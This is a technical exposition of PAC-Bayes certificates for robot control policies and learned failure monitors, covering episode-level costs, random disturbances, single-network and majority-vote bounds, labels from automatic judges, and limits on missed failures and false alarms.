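The PAC-Bayes theorem needs a cost between 0 and 1 for every pair of a predictor and a case, and it needs the cases to be independent. In image classification, a case is one labelled picture. A drone flight is harder to fit in, because it is a long chain of images and steering commands in which each image depends on the commands before it. Majumdar and colleagues solved this by treating the whole run as one case:

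| Supervised learning | Robot control |
|---|---|
| Input, such as an image | Environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles |
| Hypothesis, which turns an input into a label | Rollout, which turns an environment into a complete trajectory |
| Loss of the label | Cost of the trajectory |

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands. Running a policy in an environment for $T$ steps produces a trajectory of states and commands, so the policy assigns a trajectory to each environment, much as a classifier assigns a label to each image. The robot's physics and camera are part of this assignment. Both can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof of the theorem uses nothing about how a hypothesis works inside. Given the table, Majumdar and colleagues prove their bound for control policies in one sentence.

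Besides independent environments, these bounds assume that the engineer can compute the cost of any policy in every training environment. This is demanding because a different policy produces a different trajectory, so every candidate needs new runs, either in a simulator or, for harmless tasks such as grasping, on the robot.

### The cost of a monitor

Farid and colleagues keep the policy fixed and learn only the monitor. The policy is a black box that the engineer can run but need not understand. Because the monitor only observes, it does not change the episode. Their algorithm can therefore record each training episode once and replay the recordings to every candidate monitor, which greatly reduces the work of training.

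At each time step $t$, the monitor $f$ receives the latest few observations (for the drone, the last four depth images) and gives an output $\hat y_t$, which is 1 for a warning and 0 for silence. The label $y$ is 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it succeeds. The cost of monitor $f$ in environment $E$ is

$$C(f,E)=\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{t<T_{\text{fail}}}\hat y_t\neq y\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $T_{\text{fail}}$ is the step at which the failure happens, or $T+1$ if there is none, so that every step of a successful episode counts. The maximum is 1 if the monitor warned at least once. Here are five flights of 60 frames each:

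| Flight | First warning | Maximum before $T_{\text{fail}}$ | Label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at frame 50 | Frame 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 (true alarm) |
| Crash at frame 50 | None | 0 | 1 | 1 (missed failure) |
| Crash at frame 50 | Frame 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 (too late) |
| No crash | Frame 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 (false alarm) |
| No crash | None | 0 | 0 | 0 (correct silence) |

The formula counts a late warning as a missed one, but it still accepts some warnings that come too late to be useful. A warning at frame 49 would have a cost of 0, although the drone of Farid and colleagues needs about half a second, or ten frames, to stop. They build this lead time into the surrogate cost used for training, where the target at each frame is whether the policy will have failed a set number of frames later. To make the certificate itself count only useful warnings, an engineer can take the maximum in failing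 episodes only over frames up to ten before the crash. The cost is still 0 or 1, so the theorem still applies.

The formula also doesn't account for why the monitor gave a warning. If a shadow triggers a warning at frame 3 and the drone hits a pole at frame 50, the error is 0.

A monitor's error rate per frame is a poor guide to its error rate per episode, because a single wrong warning is enough to cause a false alarm for the whole episode. For example, a monitor that warns wrongly in one frame out of a thousand, independently from frame to frame, raises a false alarm in about 6% of successful 60-frame flights.

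The label describes what happens if nobody acts on the warning. In use, a warning stops the drone before any crash, so the engineer cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. To find the label, Farid and colleagues re-ran each stopped drone trial without the monitor. With the robot arm, they let the trial continue after a warning.

### Why N counts episodes

The bound does not require the frames of a flight to be independent, and they are far from it. For a fixed monitor, the proof uses only the costs $C(f,E_1),\dots,C(f,E_N)$. Each cost depends only on its own environment, so the costs are independent if the environments are. Farid and colleagues describe each trajectory as collapsing into a single datum.

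The drawback is that $N$ is the number of episodes, so 10,000 flights of 60 frames give $N=10{,}000$, not $600{,}000$. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a monitor fixed in advance is either right in every frame of a flight or wrong in every frame, and that its true error rate is 10%. With $N=600{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the Hoeffding form of the held-out bound adds only 0.2 percentage points to the observed rate. But the observed rate comes from 10,000 independent flights and typically differs from the true rate by 0.3 points. The supposed limit would therefore fall below the true error rate in about a quarter of samples, when it should do so in at most one in a hundred.

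$N$ also depends on which distribution the bound is meant to describe. Farid and colleagues built thousands of environments for the robot arm from 50 digital models of mugs, by sampling three mugs at a time and varying their sizes, colours and positions. The 5,000 environments used for the bound are independent draws from the possible arrangements of those 50 models, but as a sample of mugs in general they contain only 50 shapes.

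### Random dynamics

So far we have assumed that the environment determines the trajectory. But a gust of wind can decide whether a flight crashes, so the same policy can succeed on one run of a course and fail on the next.

The simplest remedy is to count the gusts as part of the environment, so that a case is an obstacle course together with the wind during one flight. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues take this idea furthest by defining a case as a complete sequence of random disturbances, one for each time step, which the rollout turns into a trajectory. The disturbances can follow a different distribution at every step, and the engineer does not need to know these distributions. Only whole sequences have to be independent of each other.

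Majumdar and colleagues also describe an alternative that puts the randomness into the drawn parameters. A draw now consists of two parts, $w=[w_{\text{int}},w_{\text{ext}}]$, where $w_{\text{int}}$ holds the network's weights and $w_{\text{ext}}$ holds the disturbances. The engineer chooses the prior $P$ and the posterior $Q$ for the weights as before. She has no control over the disturbances, so they have the same distribution $P_{\text{ext}}$ before and after training. If the two parts are independent, their divergences add up:

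$$\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|P')=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{ext}}\|P_{\text{ext}})=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),$$

where $P'$ and $Q'$ are the joint distributions of weights and disturbances. The complexity term therefore does not change at all. The training cost becomes an average over both networks and gusts, which the engineer estimates by running each environment repeatedly with fresh gusts. The repetitions make this estimate more precise, but $N$ is still the number of environments.

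This method requires sampling disturbances from the distribution the robot will meet in use. The disturbances must also be independent of the environment, because the theorem assumes that the predictor and the case are drawn separately. If some courses are windier than others, $w_{\text{ext}}$ can hold raw random numbers, which the simulator converts into gusts that suit the course.

Random dynamics complicate a monitor's labels more than its bound. Farid and colleagues assume a deterministic policy and one label per environment. If random wind affects the outcome, the label depends on the particular run as well as the environment. Recorded training episodes can still be used, since each comes with its own outcome. But re-running a stopped trial no longer shows what would have happened, because the gusts will differ.

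### What the certificate covers

For a monitor, the theorem limits the average

$$R(Q)=\mathbb E_{E}\,\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[C(f,E)\big].$$

In the running example, with 10,000 episodes as the cases, the limit on this average is 11.7%. The average counts missed failures and false alarms together. Limiting each separately requires the class frequencies.

The same monitor must be used for the whole episode, so it is drawn only once, because $C(f,E)$ is the cost of a single network running from start to end. Suppose one network in 50 warns in every frame of a successful flight and the rest never warn. Drawing one network for the whole flight gives a 2% chance of a false alarm, but drawing a new one for each of 60 frames raises that chance to 70%.

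The certificate is an average over the source, so it can hide poor performance in rare kinds of environment, such as fog. It also gives no probability for a particular flight. If an engineer can see that the course ahead is unusually cluttered, the average does not reflect that information.

The bound also does not limit the error rate of one particular network. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most 11.7% implies that at most half of the networks, weighted by $Q$, can have an error rate of 23.4% or more. For 99% confidence in a single draw, the same argument would multiply the limit by 100, which makes it vacuous. This matters because most engineers want to install one network and keep it. For the hardware trials with the drone, Farid and colleagues report selecting the single predictor with the tightest bound for each setting. The theorem allows this choice among posteriors, but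 if they then used one fixed network in every trial, the theorem did not cover it.

### Certifying one network drawn from the posterior

Catoni's bound for a single predictor, drawn once from $Q$ and then kept, is an example of a "disintegrated" bound. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, set out two more general forms. The first, due to Rivasplata and co-authors, puts the log ratio from Catoni's version into the kl bound:

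$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(f)\,\|\,R(f)\big)\le\frac1N\Big[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}\Big].$$

The bound now uses the training loss of the drawn network, which the engineer can compute exactly by replaying the $N$ episodes to it. The log ratio varies from draw to draw. Its average over $Q$ is the KL divergence, and for normal distributions with equal variances its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, or 3.2 when the divergence is 5. If the drawn network has a training loss of 0.10, the limit is 11.7%, as before, when the log ratio equals its average, and 12.1% when it is two standard deviations higher.

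*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) gives the other form. It replaces the ratio with a Rényi divergence, which, like the KL divergence, compares the whole distributions and does not depend on the draw. For normal distributions with equal variances, the version used there is twice the KL divergence, and the log term grows to $\ln(16\sqrt N/\delta^3)$. In the example, the limit becomes 12.5%.

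This second form is usually looser for a given posterior, but it makes a better training objective because the log ratio changes erratically with every draw. In one of their neural-network experiments, Viallard and colleagues used the smallest posterior variance they tried, at which any movement of the weights adds a large penalty to the bound. Three bounds based on the ratio were between 0.83 and 0.99 after training, while the Rényi bound was 0.109. The networks' measured error rates were about 0.10. Where training moved the weights much less, the ratio-based bounds were also reasonable, such as 0.018 for a measured error rate of 0.012.

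The main drawback of a disintegrated bound is that it gives the engineer less freedom. As with Catoni's version, she must decide in advance how she will choose the posterior. She also cannot keep drawing networks until she likes one. To draw ten and keep the best, she must divide $\delta$ by ten, which in the example raises a typical limit only from 11.7% to about 11.9%.

### Certifying a majority vote

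Another way to remove the randomness is to let all networks in the posterior vote, weighted by $Q$. If the vote is wrong on a case, at least half of the weight is on networks that are also wrong. The average error on that case is therefore at least one half, so the vote's error rate is at most $2R(Q)$. For the monitor, the limit doubles from 11.7% to 23.4%. The engineer also has to run many networks on every frame.

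With a monitor, the votes have to accumulate over the episode, so the system should warn once networks holding more than half of the weight have each warned at least once. If it requires a majority within a single frame, the factor of two no longer holds. Every network might warn before the crash, but each in a different frame, and the system would not warn even though $R(Q)$ is zero.

Doubling the voters' average error gives a pessimistic limit on the vote's error because, as Bastian and colleagues point out, it ignores whether the voters make their mistakes on the same cases. Suppose 30% of the weight is wrong on every case. The vote is then never wrong, but the factor-of-two limit is 60%. A second-order bound takes the probability that two randomly drawn voters are both wrong, here 0.09, and multiplies it by four to give 36%. The "C-bound" also uses how often two voters disagree, and gives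 the correct answer of 0. In practice, the engineer has to estimate these probabilities from data, which loosens the limits.

*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) derives guarantees for single classifiers from ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds. It reports limits up to twice as tight as those of popular methods, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Bastian and colleagues combine voting with a single draw. Their posterior is a distribution over the voters' weights, so one draw fixes a complete majority vote, and the disintegrated bound applies to that vote without doubling the bound. This works if the voters were fixed before the sample was drawn. To learn the voters from the same data, Bastian and colleagues split the sample in two, train a set of voters on each half, and test each set on the other half. The resulting certificate limits a weighted average of the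 two votes' error rates, so the engineer again has no separate limit for the vote she installs.

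## Using an upper estimate when the training cost cannot be computed

The certificates so far use the training cost $\hat R(Q)$, which the engineer often cannot compute from her sample. With normally distributed weights, the training cost is an average over infinitely many networks. If wind can push a robot off course, the cost depends on gusts that nobody has simulated. If software labelled the episodes, some of the errors she counts may be the software's labelling mistakes. In each case she can compute a close estimate and use it instead. The certificate remains valid if she overestimates the training cost, but it can fail if she underestimates it.

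### Why a number that is too high is safe

Let $U$ be any number with $\hat R(Q)\le U$. Whenever the PAC-Bayes theorem holds,

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat R(Q)\,|\,K\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(U\,|\,K\big).$$

The first inequality is the theorem. The second holds because the kl inverse never falls when its first argument rises. To prove this, take two training costs $a<a'$ and let $b=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(a\,|\,K)$. If $b\le a'$, there is nothing to show, because the kl inverse of $a'$ is at least $a'$ itself. If $b>a'$, consider how the coin divergence changes with its first argument:

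$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=\ln\frac ab-\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

which is negative for $a<b$. Moving from $a$ up to $a'$ therefore lowers the divergence from $b$, so $\mathrm{kl}(a'\|b)\le\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\le K$. This makes $b$ one of the error rates compatible with $a'$, and the largest such rate is at least $b$. The additive form, the quadratic form and Catoni's bounds also increase with the training cost, as their formulas show directly.

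Sometimes $U$ is an upper estimate only with probability $1-\delta'$. The certificate can then fail because the theorem's bound fails, which has probability at most $\delta$, or because $U$ is too low, which has probability at most $\delta'$. By the union bound, the certificate holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$, even if the two failures are not independent. In the running example ($N=10{,}000$, a divergence of 5 and a training cost of 0.10), an engineer who wants 99% confidence overall can set $\delta=0.009$ and $\delta'=0.001$. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.009 raises her limit of 11.7% by less than 0.01 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to estimated class frequencies, except that dividing by a frequency requires a lower estimate of it.

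An unbiased estimate of the training cost is not enough for a valid bound, because it falls below the true value about half the time. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 10% of the networks in the posterior err on every case and the others never err. The training cost and the expected cost are then both 0.10. An engineer has promised a limit on the error rate that fails with probability at most 1%. She draws 100 networks and uses their average cost as the training cost. With probability 32%, she draws eight or fewer bad networks, so her estimate is at most 0.08 and her limit is at most 9.6%, below the true rate of 10%.

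### Averaging over networks drawn from the posterior

Majumdar and colleagues correct for this by applying a kl inverse twice. They draw $L$ networks from the finished posterior and average their costs over the sample to get $\hat R_L$. With probability at least $1-\delta'$ over these draws,

$$\hat R(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\Big(\hat R_L\,\Big|\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{L}\Big).$$

They then use the right-hand side as the training cost in the main bound. In the extreme case above, with $\delta'=0.001$, the corrected value falls below 0.10 only if none of the 100 networks is bad, which happens about three times in 100,000.

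The correction depends strongly on $L$. For an estimated training cost of 0.10, with $\delta'=0.001$ and the running example's other values:

| Networks drawn | $\ln(2/\delta')/L$ | Corrected training cost | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0760 | 0.254 | 0.279 |
| 1,000 | 0.0076 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| 30,000 | 0.00025 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Training cost known exactly | 0 | 0.100 | 0.117 |

With 100 networks, uncertainty about the training cost adds far more to the limit than uncertainty about new cases does. (The 2 in the logarithm protects against errors in both directions. Only estimates that are too low matter here, so $\ln(1/\delta')$ would do, but this only reduces 0.254 to 0.246.)

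Majumdar and colleagues used 30,000 draws for an obstacle-avoidance policy with ten parameters, but only 1,000 for a neural network that controls a robot's grasp. They suspected that more draws would tighten the grasping certificate, which is consistent with the formula. If the estimated training cost is 0.20, 1,000 draws add 5.2 percentage points to the estimate, while 30,000 add only 0.9. More draws take more computing time, however, because every network has to run on every training case. With 10,000 cases, 30,000 networks require 300 million episodes.

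All these episodes count as only 30,000 draws, because one bad network can err on all 10,000 cases. An engineer can get more from the same computing time by drawing a new network for every case. Given the sample, the costs are then independent, and their average has mean $\hat R(Q)$. The correction also holds for independent costs with unequal means, so one pass through the 10,000 cases counts as 10,000 draws. One pass gives a corrected training cost of 0.112, and three passes give the 0.107 in the table.

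Unlike the theorem, which covers every posterior at once, this correction covers only the posterior from which the networks were drawn. The engineer should therefore choose a posterior before she draws the networks for the final estimate. If she estimates the training costs of ten posteriors and keeps the one with the lowest limit, she has to divide $\delta'$ by ten.

### Charging for the worst disturbance

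The same correction applies to random wind if each draw includes a gust from the distribution the robot will meet in use. Gurgen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for every disturbance up to a given strength, regardless of this distribution.

Their planner chooses from a library of short manoeuvres. For a car on a highway, these are changing to the left lane, keeping the lane and changing to the right lane. Each manoeuvre has a low-level controller that corrects deviations from the intended path. Each path also has a "funnel", computed before training, which gives a set of states for every moment of the manoeuvre. The robot is certain to be in that set if it starts inside the funnel's inlet and the disturbance stays within the permitted strength. The planner can follow one manoeuvre with another only if the end of the first funnel fits inside the inlet of the second, so a robot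 that starts in the first inlet stays inside the whole chain of funnels.

Let $c(f,E,w)$ be the real cost of planner $f$ in environment $E$ under disturbance $w$. Gurgen and colleagues replace it with a cost $C(f,E)$ for the whole chain. In the simplest version, $C$ is 1 if any part of the chain touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. If the robot hits something, the chain must touch it too, so

$$c(f,E,w)\le C(f,E)\quad\text{for every permitted } w.$$

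Because $c \le C$ in every case, a PAC-Bayes limit on the expected value of $C$ is also a limit on the expected value of $c$. No $\delta'$ is needed, because the inequality does not depend on chance. The disturbance need not be random either, and the limit would hold even if an adversary studied the obstacle course and the drawn planner before choosing the wind. The inequality instead depends on the equations of motion being right and the wind not exceeding the permitted strength.

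Gurgen and colleagues train without disturbances, so $C$ applies to the chain of manoeuvres that the planner chooses in still air. As they point out, wind can change where the robot ends up after the first manoeuvre, and so what its camera sees. The planner may then choose a different second manoeuvre, whose funnel was never part of the cost. They argue that the controllers keep the robot close to its undisturbed path, so the images should be nearly the same, and they report that their simulations with disturbances stayed below the certified limits.

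This makes a different choice unlikely but still possible. The planner scores all manoeuvres and executes the highest-scoring one. If two scores are almost equal, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order, however narrow the funnels are. The domination is proven for the first manoeuvre, which the planner chooses before any disturbance acts, but for later ones only as long as the choices stay the same. The simulations tested only some of the permitted disturbances, all of which the claim covers.

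If the wind changes none of the planner's choices, $c\le C$. Otherwise, $c$ is at most 1. The real expected cost is therefore at most the limit on $C$ plus the probability that the wind changes at least one choice during an episode. If the worst permitted wind does this in 2% of episodes, the limit rises by two percentage points. A stricter remedy would include in $C$ every manoeuvre that the planner could choose from any state at the end of the previous funnel. This would restore the proof but could make $C$ much higher.

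An engineer can also use a dominating cost for a failure monitor. If the recording of an episode is too poor to show whether the robot failed, the engineer can count the monitor's decision as an error. With 100 such episodes among 10,000, this raises the training cost by at most one percentage point.

### Labels from an automatic judge

Suppose a model watches the recordings and labels each episode as a failure or a success. Let $\tilde R(Q)$ be the training cost according to this judge, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the $N$ episodes that it mislabels. In an episode with a correct label, the judged cost and the true cost are the same. In a mislabelled episode, they differ by at most 1. Averaging over the sample and the posterior gives

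$$\hat R(Q)\;\le\;\tilde R(Q)+\varepsilon.$$

*From Ambiguity to Action* (2026) proves the corresponding inequality for expected costs, including losses that change gradually with the label error. In the sample version, $\varepsilon$ depends only on the labels, so the inequality holds for all posteriors at once. The engineer can therefore also train on the judge's labels.

For a monitor, the label includes the time of the failure. If the judge places a crash too late, a late warning can be counted as timely, so $\varepsilon$ has to include such errors. Placing the crash too early is safe because it leaves fewer frames for a valid warning, which can only raise the monitor's cost.

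In the worst case, the judge errs only where the monitor also errs, and the judged cost is too low by the full $\varepsilon$. This is a real danger because a monitor trained on the judge's labels learns to repeat the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated, the judged cost would usually be too high. For example, if the monitor's true error rate were 10% and the judge mislabeled 2.4% of episodes at random, the judged rate would be about 11.9%. Adding $\varepsilon$ would then make the estimate needlessly high, but the engineer cannot tell which case applies without more information.

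To bound $\varepsilon$, she can draw 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes at random and have a person label them. If the judge was wrong on 10 of them, the exact binomial form of the held-out bound gives an upper limit of 2.4% on $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of 0.001. With a judged training cost of 0.10, this raises the final limit from 11.7% to 14.3%. If the person finds no mistakes, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is still 0.7%.

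She can also choose the value of $\varepsilon$ in advance. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines a model's labels with human experts' labels so that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of a given dataset is mislabelled. The method needs an uncertainty score for each of the model's labels. Experts first label a small random subset. For every threshold $u$, the method uses these expert labels to calculate an upper limit on the share of the dataset that has both a score of at most $u$ and a wrong model label. It then finds the lowest score at which this limit exceeds $\varepsilon$, and experts label every case with that score or a higher one.

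The method can check many thresholds without dividing $\alpha$ among them. The share of wrong labels below the threshold can only grow as the threshold rises, so it first exceeds $\varepsilon$ at a single point. The method makes an error only if it passes this point, which requires the upper limit to be too low at that one threshold. Poor uncertainty scores give the experts more work but do not affect the guarantee.

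Their guarantee treats the episodes as fixed and takes probabilities only over the labelling, so it can be used directly in the PAC-Bayes bound with $\delta'=\alpha$. The engineer has to choose her upper limit carefully, because Candès and colleagues also allow one based on the normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. If she uses a limit valid at any sample size, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.001$, a judged training cost of 0.10 gives a certificate of 12.8%.

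In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model judge searches the web when it is uncertain about a case and abstains if it remains uncertain. With confidence $1-\delta$, its error rate on the cases it does judge is below a chosen level. An engineer using such a judge has to get labels elsewhere for the episodes on which it abstains, or count each as an error. If she dropped them, the remaining episodes would no longer be a random sample from the source.

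### Corrected estimates are not upper estimates

Much recent work on automatic judges aims for an accurate estimate instead of an upper limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A system with a true accuracy of 90% then gets an average score of 84%, while one with an accuracy of 50% gets 60%. The average score is too low when the true accuracy is above 75% and too high when it is below, so the engineer cannot know in advance whether the raw score overstates the system's accuracy.

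Lee and colleagues use human-labelled cases to estimate the judge's two error rates, then correct the judge's score for them. The corrected score is centred near the truth, so it is too low about as often as it is too high. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, but it relies on a large-sample approximation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This makes the estimate less variable but adds a small bias, and it provides no upper limit either.

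Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, come closer to what a certificate needs. They test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$, using a few human labels and many judge labels. If the judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the successes, a true failure rate of $\alpha$ corresponds to a flagged rate of

$$\alpha'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

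With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, certifying a failure rate below 10% requires a flagged rate below 13.5%. Feng and colleagues' test lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error in the estimated rates. According to the abstract, the test controls false certifications at finite sample sizes, but the theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation can be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few human labels. They suggest using exact binomial limits instead, which would make the approach compatible with a PAC-Bayes certificate.

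These corrections are also harder to apply to a monitor chosen after the labelling. The engineer would need to know how often the judge errs on the episodes that the monitor gets wrong, and that rate differs from one posterior to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns against using one calibration of a judge for several models without justification. The bound that adds $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem by assuming the worst case.

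Having the judge label more episodes does not solve the problem, because it shrinks $K$ in the PAC-Bayes bound but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives a similar example with two candidate designs and a model that predicts a higher value for the worse one. If a procedure treats the predictions as real measurements, its confidence level keeps rising and it certifies the worse design with probability one, without measuring either design.

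### The cost of each safety margin

A valid upper estimate can still make a certificate useless, because every margin raises the limit. If the engineer in the running example estimates her training cost from 30,000 networks and allows for 2.4% wrong labels, her training cost rises from 0.10 to 0.131 and her limit from 11.7% to 15.0%. Almost all of the increase comes from these two margins, because dividing the failure probability three ways, with $\delta=0.008$ for the theorem and 0.001 for each estimate, adds only 0.22 to a log term of 9.90.

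Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certified an ordinary trained network without changing it. They trained a second predictor with a good certificate of its own and used unlabelled images to limit how often the two disagree. The first network can be wrong only where the second is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two limits. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the randomised second predictor had a PAC-Bayes limit of 2.28%. The limit for the ordinary network was 4.83%, although it misclassified only 0.50% of test images. The sum is so loose partly because it counts every disagreement as an error of the ordinary network, which was the more accurate of the two. Bazinet and colleagues also attribute the looseness to the randomness of the second predictor and the sampling needed to average over it.

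A large enough margin can cancel the benefit of the additional data. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, Feng and colleagues found that a weak judge made their test less likely to certify a good system than a test based on the human labels alone. In the monitor example, if the engineer discarded the judge and used only her 1,000 human-labelled episodes, the same training cost and divergence would give a limit of 15.7%, compared with 14.3% for all 10,000 judged episodes. If the human check had found 25 wrong labels instead of 10, the limit with the judge would be 16.4%, and she would get a lower limit without it.

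## Limits on missed failures and false alarms with estimated class frequencies

The certificates so far limit a monitor's overall error rate, which counts missed failures and false alarms equally. For a drone, a missed failure means a crash and a false alarm only an unnecessary stop, so an engineer will usually want a separate limit on each conditional rate. These limits are harder to obtain because the conditional rates depend on how often the system fails, which the engineer can only estimate from a sample.

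### A monitor that never warns

When failures are uncommon, a monitor that never warns can have a low overall error rate. Farid and colleagues use a toy problem to show that this rate can even be the lowest possible. Each episode has one time step, in which the monitor receives an observation $o$ but not the noise $\epsilon$. Both are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The episode fails if $o+\epsilon\ge c$, and the monitor is given the threshold $c$.

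To get the lowest overall error rate, the monitor should warn whenever failure is at least as likely as success. The noise is symmetric around zero, so this happens exactly when $o\ge c$. Raising the threshold makes failures rarer and changes how this optimal monitor performs:

| Threshold $c$ | Episodes that fail | Overall error rate | Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
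| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 22% | 44% | 13% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

At $c=1$, the chance of failure is just under one half even after the observation that most strongly indicates failure, so the optimal monitor never warns. It misses every failure but has the lowest overall error rate in the table. More data would not help, because no monitor could achieve a lower overall error rate even if the engineer knew both distributions exactly.

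A monitor that gives the two conditional rates equal importance ($c=1$) warns whenever $o$ exceeds 0.25. It misses only 6% of failures but raises a false alarm in 29% of successful episodes. Its overall error rate is 27%, more than twice that of the monitor that never warns.

The same thing can happen in industrial inspection. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, studied photographs of welds, about one in 45 of them defective. They used conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a stated probability. In a test where human checks were expensive, their weaker network identified only 7% of the defects when this guarantee covered all welds together, but 87% when it covered defective and sound welds separately. With a better network, the figures were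 85% and 89%.

### Weighting the two conditional rates

Let $p_F$ and $p_S$ be the true shares of episodes that fail and succeed. Let $J_F(Q)$ be the joint rate of missed failures and $J_S(Q)$ the joint rate of false alarms, both averaged over the posterior. Farid and colleagues propose to limit a weighted sum of the two conditional rates,

$$W(Q)=\theta\,\frac{J_F(Q)}{p_F}+(1-\theta)\,\frac{J_S(Q)}{p_S},$$

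where the engineer chooses a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With $\theta=1$, this is the missed-failure rate, and with $\theta=0$ it is the false-alarm rate. With $\theta=p_F$, it is the overall error rate. Minimising the overall error rate therefore gives missed failures a weight equal to their frequency, which is tiny when failures are rare.

In *PAC-Bayesian learning with asymmetric cost*, Llorens and Wang (2011) objected that PAC-Bayes bounds implicitly weight the two types of error by the class proportions in the training data. Their method minimises an asymmetric bound, which lets the engineer choose a model while requiring a certain level of performance on one class.

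The PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover the weighted sum if the observed frequencies $\hat p_F$ and $\hat p_S$ are used in the weights, because its proof assumes that the losses of a given predictor are independent. With these weights, the loss in each episode depends on how many of the others failed. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 episodes fail, a missed failure has a loss of $\theta/0.1=10\theta$. If one more of the 10,000 had failed, the loss for every missed failure would be slightly lower.

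Dividing by the observed frequency of failures can also make the limit too low. Suppose the true frequency is 10% but the sample contains 10.6%, which is about two standard deviations too many. A valid limit of 3% on the joint rate then becomes 28.3%, when the correct result is 30%.

### Replacing the frequencies with lower limits

Farid and colleagues replace each observed frequency with a lower limit on the true one. They derive it from Bernstein's inequality, which, unlike Hoeffding's, takes account of the variance. For an event with frequency $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is small for rare events. In their version, each of the two inequalities

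$$\hat p_i-p_i\;\le\;\frac{10}{3}\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},\qquad i=F,S,$$

fails with probability at most $\delta/2$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $p_i$, and its smaller root is the lower limit $\underline p_i$. With 1,000 failures among 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the lower limits are 7.9% for failures and 87.5% for successes. (The exact binomial form would give 9.2% for failures, so there is room for improvement.)

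The new loss uses these lower limits as denominators:

$$\ell(f,E)=\frac{\theta}{\underline p_F}\,\mathbf 1[\text{missed failure}]+\frac{1-\theta}{\underline p_S}\,\mathbf 1[\text{false alarm}].$$

Smaller denominators make both weights larger, so the expected value of $\ell$ is an upper estimate of $W(Q)$ whenever the lower limits hold.

The PAC-Bayes theorem needs losses between 0 and 1, but with $\theta=1$ a missed failure now costs $1/0.079=12.6$. Farid and colleagues therefore divide the loss by

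$$C=\frac{\theta}{\underline p_F}+\frac{1-\theta}{\underline p_S},$$

apply the additive form of the bound, and multiply the result by $C$. This also multiplies the complexity term by $C$. (Dividing by the larger of the two weights would be enough, since no episode can be both a missed failure and a false alarm.)

In the last step, they return to the training error with observed frequencies, $\hat W(Q)$. Let $\underline p$ be the smaller of the two lower limits. From the quadratic, replacing the observed frequencies with the lower limits multiplies the training error by at most $1+\rho$, where

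$$\rho=\frac{10}{3}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\underline p)\ln(2/\delta)}{N\underline p}}.$$

If $\hat W(Q)$ is at most 1/2, this adds at most $\rho/2$. The bound that their proof aims for is therefore

$$W(Q)\;\le\;\hat W(Q)+\frac53\sqrt{\frac{(1-\underline p)\ln(2/\delta)}{N\underline p}}+C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of the 1,000 failing episodes in the training sample, and the KL divergence is 5. With $\theta=1$, the first square-root term is 0.13. Multiplying by $C$ raises the ordinary complexity term from 0.027 to 0.34. The limit on the missed-failure rate is then 68%.

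### Four problems in the proof

The following check of the proof is original analysis and does not come from a published source.

The most serious problem is that the new loss still depends on the sample. Farid and colleagues state that it does not rely on quantities that vary with the sample, but their appendix computes the lower limits $\underline p_F$ and $\underline p_S$ from the estimates $\hat p_F$ and $\hat p_S$. These limits solve the problem of underestimation, but the PAC-Bayes theorem would apply directly only if the engineer knew lower limits on the frequencies before drawing the sample.

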